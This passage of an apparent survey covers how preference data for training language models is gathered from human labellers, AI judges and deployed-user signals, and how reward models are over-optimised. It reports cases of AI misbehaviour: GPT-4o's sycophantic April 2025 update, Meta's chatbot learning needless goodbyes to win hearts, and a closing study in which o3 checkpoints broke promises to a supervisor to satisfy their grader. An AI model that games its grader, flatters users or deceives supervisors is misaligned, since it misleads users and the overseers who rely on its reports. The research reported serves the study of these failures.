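*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where users submit their own data and vote between two complete analyses. Three AI judges agreed with users almost equally often, on 66–67% of 500 votes, but their rankings of 12 models had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the users' ranking.

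Random disagreements would mostly cancel out in a ranking, but some of these were systematic. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the judges. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. The judges chose the more correct report in 68–78% of these cases, while users chose it in 40.5%.

These numbers can't show that users were wrong, since the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. Each pair also had only one user's vote, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed.

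### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divided the labelling between people and models on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used 26 million of them to train a family of reward models. More than 99% of the 40 million pairs contained text written by language models. The labelling had two stages, and people took part only in the first.

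1. Language models describe each pair in the first stage. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good response should contain, and they write a short guideline for choosing.
2. People label a "gold" set. They may use search engines and AI models, but they must make the final decision themselves.
3. Language models label a larger "silver" set. The researchers train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold one.
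4. For each gold pair, the system looks for similar unlabelled pairs. It retrieves eight if the reward model chose wrongly, and fewer if it chose correctly. With *p* as the probability it gave to the correct choice, the number is 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, so a hesitant 0.6 brings in four new pairs and a confident 0.95 brings in one.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their instructions as worked examples. The researchers combine the verdicts and train again.

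Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, the best reward model checked the remaining tens of millions. Pairs stayed if the model agreed with their existing labels, and language models judged the rest, again with gold examples. A separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs filtered the data further.

The paper reports that humans checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The true number may be much lower, since the team labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That would be less than 0.5% of the final training set.

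The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. The gain depended on curation as well as quantity. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the starting data, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best model.

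Liu and colleagues measured what people contributed by repeating the first round with parts of the process removed. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for filtering by people. Giving the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points over using them unaided. A separate experiment varied the help people received.

| How people labelled the pairs | Average score |
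|---|---|
| No new pairs | 71.0 |
| Saw only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also saw the AI-written description and guideline | 72.1 |
| Also used search engines and AI models | 74.2 |

People's unaided choices added only 0.4 points, which could be chance, since reward models trained on the experiment's three sets of pairs had already differed by up to 0.6. The large gain came from people with good tools and specific guidance, and some of it probably reflects better fact-checking more than better knowledge of what people like. The experiment provides little evidence about how to label subjective writing, such as condolence letters, because the annotators prioritized objective pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, and only 4.1% of the data was creative writing.

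Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold set by different methods. Unaided language models matched the original labels on 63% of subjective pairs, people without AI tools on 76%, and language models with human guidance and gold examples on 84%. But the original labels came from people who had AI help, which gives the assisted methods an advantage.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

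A developer who needs a win rate, not training data, can get by with far fewer human labels. Suppose a judge compares a new model with the current one on 10,000 pairs and reports a 58% win rate. People then label 500 of those pairs, chosen at random. On these 500 the judge reports 57% and people report 53%, so the judge is 4 points too generous to the new model:

corrected win rate = 58% + (53% − 57%) = 54%

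Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Nakamura and colleagues use the same kind of correction to estimate how many texts in a collection are ambiguous.

The correction works only if the 500 pairs represent the other 9,500. If people label just the pairs on which the judge seems unsure, its error there will probably differ from its error elsewhere. The developer can still choose such pairs more often, but must then give each one proportionally less weight. The judge also has to be the same version with the same instructions throughout. The 4-point correction applies only to these two models, because the judge may favour a third model more or less. People's labels also have to measure what the developer cares about. If readers can't tell that a fond memory is invented, the correction will move the estimate towards their mistake.

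Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample. That uncertainty depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs, even when the disagreements nearly cancel out on average.

| Pairs on which judge and people disagree | 95% interval for the corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54% ± 2.9 points |
| 20% | 54% ± 3.9 points |
| 30% | 54% ± 4.8 points |

The 500 human labels alone would give 53% ± 4.4 points. If the judge disagrees with people on more than about a quarter of pairs, as DSArena's judges did, this correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Giving the judge less weight solves the problem. The sum above equals 53% + (58% − 57%), which is the human result plus the one point by which the judge favours the new model more on the full set than on the sample. With 30% disagreement, that one point should get a weight of about 0.4, which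 gives 53.4% ± 4.0 points.

The method corrects an average but not the individual labels, so a reward model trained on the 10,000 AI labels would still learn the judge's mistakes. A developer who wants separate results for ten equally common topics would have only 50 human labels for each, and the intervals would be about three times as wide.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits one subjective judgement into items that a judge can check separately. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The judge's checks include whether the response lists exactly five, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the language is engaging. Some rubrics give each item a weight and subtract points for common mistakes. A language model usually writes a new rubric for every prompt.

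Suppose a rubric for condolence letters gives 2 points for expressing sympathy and 3 for offering specific help. The plain letter only expresses sympathy and scores 2, while the warm letter does both and scores 5. If the warm letter also contains an invented memory, adding an item worth 5 points for using only details the user supplied would reverse the result, 7 points to 5. The rubric can therefore catch an error that many readers would miss, but only if its writer thought of it, and the winner depends on the weights.

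Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't always remove the subjectivity. The museum rubric lists "conveys a sense of intrigue" as a hard rule, though two curators could easily disagree about it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviours and less about subjective qualities. Language models were reliable where experts agreed most, and were much more reliable than crowd workers.

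Items that are easy to check can also fail to measure what matters. Nakamura and colleagues observe that counting a keyword is perfectly repeatable but usually a poor measure of the concept behind it. Sun and colleagues warn that a rubric that rewards caveats and limitations may undervalue insight and clear presentation. A condolence letter could satisfy every item and still read like a completed form, because no item covers how the sentences fit together.

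### Whether human preference labels are still needed

Lambert cites early research in which AI feedback fully replaced human preference labels, mostly in tests of chat. AI feedback is much cheaper, and AI judges keep improving while the cost of human labour stays about the same. Nakamura and colleagues argue that agreement rates also give little reason to prefer human coders for quality, even attentive ones. In their study, crowd workers agreed with the three researchers less than recent models did. Liu and colleagues, who relied heavily on people, still found language models more efficient and reliable for mathematics and code.

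On the other side, Lambert describes human data as noisy but not very biased, and AI data as consistent but more biased. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. Liu and colleagues got no satisfactory results from fully automatic labelling, though they couldn't afford to use the newest models at scale. The leading laboratories value their own human data, but this is weaker evidence for using human labels because they don't publish comparisons showing how much the data helps.

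Much of the disagreement depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Given a written definition, a model can identify passages about taxes as well as a person can, but no definition determines which condolence letter a grieving colleague would rather receive. If an AI judge and informed readers consistently choose different letters, the judge has failed to predict the preference it was supposed to measure.

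People may need to supply only a small share of the labels. Lambert describes research in which the best results came from sending difficult items to people and the rest to AI. For evaluation, a few hundred human labels on randomly chosen items can reveal an AI judge's bias, but the developer has to collect them again for each new model.

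## Feedback from users of a deployed model

People who use a released model react to its responses without being asked. They copy a condolence letter into an email, ask for another version, complain or leave. Developers can collect these signals at almost no cost, and the signals come from people with real needs. But the developer has to guess what a click or a departure meant because the user, unlike an annotator, wasn't answering a question the developer wrote.

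### What each signal might mean

Suppose a user has just received a condolence letter from a chatbot. Each thing the user does next has more than one plausible explanation.

| Signal | What it might mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The user liked the letter | The chat is ending pleasantly, or an earlier reply was good |
| Thumbs-down | The letter was poor | The model rightly refused part of the request |
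| Regenerating | The first letter missed the mark | The user wants several drafts to choose from |
| Copying | The user will send the letter | The user wants to show a friend how bad it is |
| Editing | Something was wrong | The user is adding details that only they know |
| Complaint or correction in the next message | The letter ignored the request | The user left something out of the request |
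| Continuing the chat | The user is enjoying it | The user still hasn't got a usable letter |
| Returning another day | The product is useful | Habit, or no convenient alternative |

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant. Users clicked "dislike" only 65 times, or about once in every 600 sessions. They repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. Explicit complaints (199) and dismissals (187) were also rare, but more common than dislikes.

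Simple rules found most of these signals, and a language model then checked the matches. Two very similar messages in a row counted as a repeat or a rephrasing. The researchers also flagged 756 cases of skimming, in which the next message arrived within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the response. Both rules can produce false positives. Someone who asks for a letter to a colleague and then for one to the colleague's mother sends two similar messages without complaining about either letter. Someone who replies quickly may have found the one line they needed.

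Silence after a complaint is also an unreliable sign that the user is satisfied. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem. A developer who counted only repeated complaints would record those users as satisfied.

Long conversations with a character chatbot may well be a sign of enjoyment, but in WildChat, the collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, they were mostly a sign that the user still needed something. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the WildChat users' messages. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were renewed attempts at the same request, with some feedback on what was missing.

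Whether users return is closer to what a company ultimately cares about, but it is hard to trace to any one response. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) studied new users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users who gave hearts to a larger share of responses on their first day had higher odds of being active in the second week, by 8% for each 10-percentage-point difference. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful people may both give more hearts and return more.

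### Who leaves a rating

According to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), only 1–3% of users are willing to rate responses, and those who do often hold extreme opinions. The paper did not measure the 1–3% figure itself. The share of responses that receive a rating can be much lower. On Meta AI, for example, about 0.1% of messages received a heart.

Even if only a small share of users rate responses, a product with millions of users collects plenty of ratings. But the users who rate may differ from those who don't, and some responses attract more ratings than others. In an invented example, 10,000 users receive a plain condolence letter and 10,000 receive a warm one that ends with a friendly goodbye. The goodbye makes satisfied users more likely to leave a rating.

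| | Plain letter | Warm letter |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs-up | 1%, or 80 | 2.5%, or 175 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down | 4%, or 80 | 4%, or 120 |
| Positive share of all ratings | 50% | 59% |

The warm letter satisfies 1,000 fewer people but gets better ratings. Adding more users would not correct this, but developers can correct it by asking a random sample of users directly, provided that most of them answer. They can't do this constantly, because frequent requests may make people less satisfied.

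*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that copying has the same problem. A user copies a response only if they like it and have a reason to copy it. Suppose 80 out of 100 users like a factual answer and half of those 80 copy it. Of the 60 who don't copy it, 40 liked it. If 80 out of 100 also like a conversational reply, but only one in twenty of those 80 copies it, then 76 of the 96 who don't copy it liked it. A reward model that treated every uncopied response as a failure would be wrong about most of them. It would also learn to score factual answers above conversational replies, even though users like both equally often.

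The method estimates two probabilities for each response: that the user likes it, and that the user is inclined to act, for example by copying it. The logs show only the product of the two. A copying rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users like the reply and 5% of those copy it, or that 8% like it and half of those copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it has already distinguished these cases correctly. The experiments simulated copying on existing preference datasets, so they don't show whether real users behave as the method assumes.

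### Learning from conversation logs

Users explain their dissatisfaction in words far more often than they click a feedback button, and several groups have tried to turn those explanations into training data. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat. GPT-4 searched them for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Its agreement with human experts, which was similar to the experts' agreement with one another, was moderate for dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50) and better for satisfaction (0.69).

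The response a user criticised became the rejected half of a preference pair. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, for instance a more concise answer, and wrote a new response as the preferred half. In a second version of the data, the model to be trained wrote both halves. The whole process produced 20,281 samples.

Training on the GPT-4 version raised the small model Phi 3's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of open-ended requests, from 24.3% to 34.9%. But training on a comparison dataset with no user feedback, in which GPT-4 chose between its own responses, raised it to 32.5%. For another model, Qwen 2, the comparison dataset worked slightly better than the GPT-4 version. The user feedback therefore seems to have added little on general tests.

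Training on WildFeedback helped more on requests like those in the logs. On a separate set of 540 such requests, an AI judge preferred a Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback 45.5% of the time and one trained on the comparison data 38.8% of the time. The WildFeedback model's share of wins rose to 50.8% when the judge had a checklist of what users had wanted. Even with such a checklist, the judge agreed with people only 57% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

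Wang and colleagues, who gave the 1–3% figure above, also trained on criticised responses from this dataset. They had the model write a new response after reading the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer that response to the criticised one. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 37.7% to 46.6% on AlpacaEval 2, without adjustment for length. More than half of the gain came from a warm-up on 491 pairs in which a user had complained about the first response and been satisfied by a revision. A rival method that used praised replies as its good examples lowered the score to 20.6%. This may be due more to the age of the replies than to the use of praise, since they came from early versions of ChatGPT and may have taught a newer model to write like an older one.

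### When users' criticism doesn't help

Liu, Zhang and Choi of New York University got more mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. But GPT-4o-mini, used to label feedback automatically, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

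The researchers then tested whether it helps to know what a user complained about. GPT-4o-mini wrote new responses to requests whose original answers users had criticised, either from the request alone or from the request and the criticism. The researchers trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate these responses, using 20,000 conversations in each condition. An AI judge scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer requests from real users in WildBench. The table gives the scores for the models trained on WildChat.

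| Responses used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| To criticised requests, without the criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| To criticised requests, with the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Including the criticism gave the best MT-Bench scores but clearly worse ones on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its score before this training. Training on Chatbot Arena conversations produced the same drop on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users state exactly what they want, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows their requests less closely.

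The way the examples are built could contribute to this. Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter, then complains that it doesn't mention the fishing trips, and the improved letter mentions them. A model trained to produce the improved letter from the first message alone is learning to make up details that the user hasn't given.

In the logs, requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for doing something it should have refused. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem with users who wanted "unfiltered" answers. They instructed the models to keep the preferred responses safe, but acknowledged that this was not foolproof.

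### Reinforcement learning from users' conversations

Jin and colleagues used written feedback and a profile of each user in two methods. They classified all user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% repeated or revised an earlier request and included feedback, 4.8% did so without feedback, and 1.25% were praise. The rest opened a conversation or made a new request. The first method had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite its response using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. The second generated 64 responses to a request and picked the best and worst with a reward model that was given a summary of the user's past preferences.

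An AI judge compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons. The first method raised this to 52.0% and the second to 51.3%. Ten people also judged 50 responses each, and the two trained models beat the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

Users' feedback explains only part of the improvement. When the model rewrote its responses without seeing the feedback and trained on the rewrites, it still reached 46.3%. Filtering mattered more. Without a reward model to discard poor rewrites and low-quality examples, the first method gained only 2.5 points instead of more than 20. Much of the apparent learning from users may therefore come from the reward model.

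The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3. Llama wrote the new replies, so a user's complaint that a letter was too long, for example, was applied to a letter the user had never seen. The paper also reports better scores on mathematics and science questions, but those came from simulated users who pointed out errors in 10,000 worked solutions, so they are not evidence about real users.

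### Mouse and eye movements

Some signals need no deliberate action from the user. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 59 paid online workers asked chatbots 1,336 questions about topics they had chosen. A website recorded each worker's mouse position, and a webcam estimated where they were looking, about ten times a second. For 695 of the questions, workers saw two responses side by side and chose one.

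Reward models given only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used measures such as how long the worker spent on each response and how far down they read was right 64% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the choices on which they later tested the model. When the model used every measure instead of those 50, its accuracy was 61%.

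They then used each reward model's predictions to train eight small language models and had an AI judge score the responses from 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy on workers' choices | Average gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Eyes, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without eyes | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and eyes | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

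The most accurate predictions did not produce the best language models. The researchers suspect that noise in the eye-tracking data hurt the results, especially for long responses. Choices predicted from mouse movements were better training data than the workers' actual choices, probably because the training method gave more weight to confident predictions and the actual choices came with no measure of confidence.

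Mouse movements were most informative for long responses, because people had to move the mouse to scroll. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and knew that a camera was tracking their eyes. People who glance at an answer on a phone may produce much weaker signals.

### Consent and privacy

Researchers obtained these data on different terms. WildChat's users received free access to a chatbot in exchange for their conversations. Hong and colleagues used logs from people who had joined an opt-in programme and removed identifying details before building their test. Chang and colleagues obtained each worker's consent and kept no video, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track users without asking. Mouse tracking makes this easy because it needs no camera and users would have no reason to notice it.

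Nie and colleagues describe automatic checks that remove high-risk identifiers from conversations with Meta's character chatbots before the conversations reach annotators or are used for training. The remaining details can still identify people. A request for a condolence letter might mention an illness, an office and the date of a funeral, and a colleague could recognise the family without seeing a name. Asking for permission protects users better, but it adds another selection problem, because the people who agree to share their conversations may not be typical.

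### User signals as rewards

A signal can be useful for comparing models but bad to train on. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million Meta AI conversations to predict whether a response would get a heart from the user. The reward model's average score predicted the change in hearts during A/B tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to win hearts.

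They then used it as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

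The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one when they finish a chat. The model with the highest weight started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, sometimes turn after turn. Both models trained for hearts also became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so training for hearts did little to prevent false answers that users liked.

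Nie and colleagues experimented with five signals from character chatbots: continuing within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. Predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up agreed well with their reward model for annotators' preferences when they compared versions. Even so, they concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards, for four reasons:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs-up would learn to write a long letter at once instead of asking what the colleague's father was like.
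- **Farewells.** Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common, so training encourages both.
- **Uneven rates across uses.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes one reply better than another.
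- **Carry-over from earlier turns.** A user who is already happy may reward a mediocre reply. The reward model then learns to detect the user's mood from the earlier messages and pays too little attention to the latest response.

Meta therefore used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores when choosing good responses for fine-tuning. This optimizes the scores less strongly, because the model learns to imitate a fixed set of responses and isn't repeatedly updated toward new ones that score higher.

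### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

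Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model to get a feel for it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release checks tested for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' unease and released the model.

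The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that launching the update was "the wrong call".

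OpenAI could directly observe the new reward, the favourable tests and the change in behaviour, but it was much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had more bluntly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

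Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so the episode alone doesn't show how much that reward contributed. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence of the general effect of rewarding users' reactions, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to those reactions. However, it measured cheerfulness and needless goodbyes, not whether the chatbot agreed with people who were wrong.

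The failure of the A/B test is easier to explain. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to help train the model, so a response that pleased users at the expense of their interests could score well in both training and testing. Annotators can also favor such responses, as an earlier section described.

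OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. Testers' impressions could be enough to stop a release even when an A/B test looked good. OpenAI would also give some updates first to users who volunteered to provide detailed feedback, and would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

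It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But long-term signals are harder to learn from, and Han and colleagues warn of this difficulty in predicting whether users will return. Some people may also keep coming back to a chatbot because it agrees with them.

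## Training on preferences, and why each round needs new data

Meta's experiment with hearts showed that a flawed signal does more damage the harder a developer trains on it, and annotators' preferences carry a similar risk. Developers train on these preferences mainly through rejection sampling, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation.

### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, the reward model picks the examples that the language model then learns to imitate. Nie and colleagues list the steps for Meta's character chatbots:

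1. Take a prompt from recent conversations and choose a suitable language model to answer it.
2. Generate *k* responses.
3. Score each response with the reward model.
4. Keep the best response if its score reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, drop the prompt.
5. Fine-tune the chatbot on the responses that remain.

Suppose a model writes ten condolence letters and only the highest-scoring one becomes a training example. If the scores follow a bell curve, that letter will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's mean. The best of 100 letters would average about 2.5, so writing ten times as many letters raises the expected score by only about one standard deviation.

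The model that generates the examples can be larger than the one trained on them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of an earlier family of chat models, describes sampling only from the largest model and fine-tuning the smaller ones on its best responses. For the character chatbots, Meta drew some examples from 405-billion-parameter models but deployed only 70-billion-parameter ones.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

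Reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch of responses, so the next batch comes from a model that has already changed. This can take the model much further from its starting point, towards responses unlike any that annotators judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which training tries to maximise:

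average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near responses that the reward model can score accurately and stops the model from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

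This objective has an exact solution, which adjusts each response's original probability according to its reward:

π(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Suppose 1% of the starting model's condolence letters contain an invented memory, and the reward model scores those letters 2 points higher than the others. The table shows how common letters with invented memories would become.

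| Penalty strength β | Letters with an invented memory |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

The same error in the reward model has little effect under a strong penalty but dominates the result under a weak one. But a strong penalty holds back real improvements just as much, because the formula treats points a letter deserves the same as points it doesn't.

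### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, the term cancels out, which is fortunate because Z(x) would be very expensive to calculate. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss from earlier gives the DPO loss:

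loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_chosen|x) / π_start(y_chosen|x)) − β log(π(y_rejected|x) / π_start(y_rejected|x)))

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Training then makes the chosen letter more likely and the rejected one less likely. With β at 0.1, the two logarithms must differ by 20 before the formula gives the annotator's choice an 88% chance. In letters of 200 tokens, a difference of 20 requires only a 5% rise in the probability of each token in the chosen letter and a 5% fall for each token in the rejected one.

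DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't have to generate responses during training. But the preference pairs stay the same while the model changes, so it eventually learns from comparisons between responses it would no longer write. In online DPO, the current model writes new responses during training and a reward model compares them.

Meta's character team switched from online DPO to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the others. In an A/B test, the GRPO model raised engagement breadth, roughly how regularly people use the chatbots, by 1.52% over the online DPO model. Nie and colleagues think GRPO did better because it learns from the score of every response. They kept ordinary DPO for small, urgent fixes to safety or style.

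### How real quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on its choices, optimised a language model against each one, and used the gold model to check the results.

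As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the score from the reward model used in training generally kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* as constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score was approximately:

best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*)

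Best-of-*n* sampling means using the highest-scoring of *n* responses without further training. Its gain peaks at a distance of *d* = *a*/2*b* and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

Noise explains part of the gap between the two scores, because the top-scoring letter usually owes some of its score to luck. But simple noise would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

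Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than guessing, and going over the same data four times didn't help. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

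The study leaves out the mistakes people make, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. If the gold model scored invented memories highly, a language model that learned to invent them would count as an improvement.

### What later work changed

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation can begin during the first pass through the training data.

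The 2022 study also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. In NVIDIA's later experience, described earlier, larger models exploit reward models more often. Both models in the 2022 study were small by current standards, so its result is weak evidence about today's models.

A newer result concerns how far a developer can go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, showed that with *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

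√(min(log *M*, *K*))

The smaller of *K* and log *M* sets the limit. The data can support more optimisation until *K* reaches log *M*. Going further brings no more real gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as much data therefore justifies raising *K* by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, even when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. However, they only selected or reweighted responses from one unchanging model. In practice, a developer can train that model, collect comparisons of its new responses and repeat the process.

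### Models that side with the grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they studied could not do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developer wants whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

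The researchers therefore set up a conflict between what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership valued. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and fine-tuned the copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership valued honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

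| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

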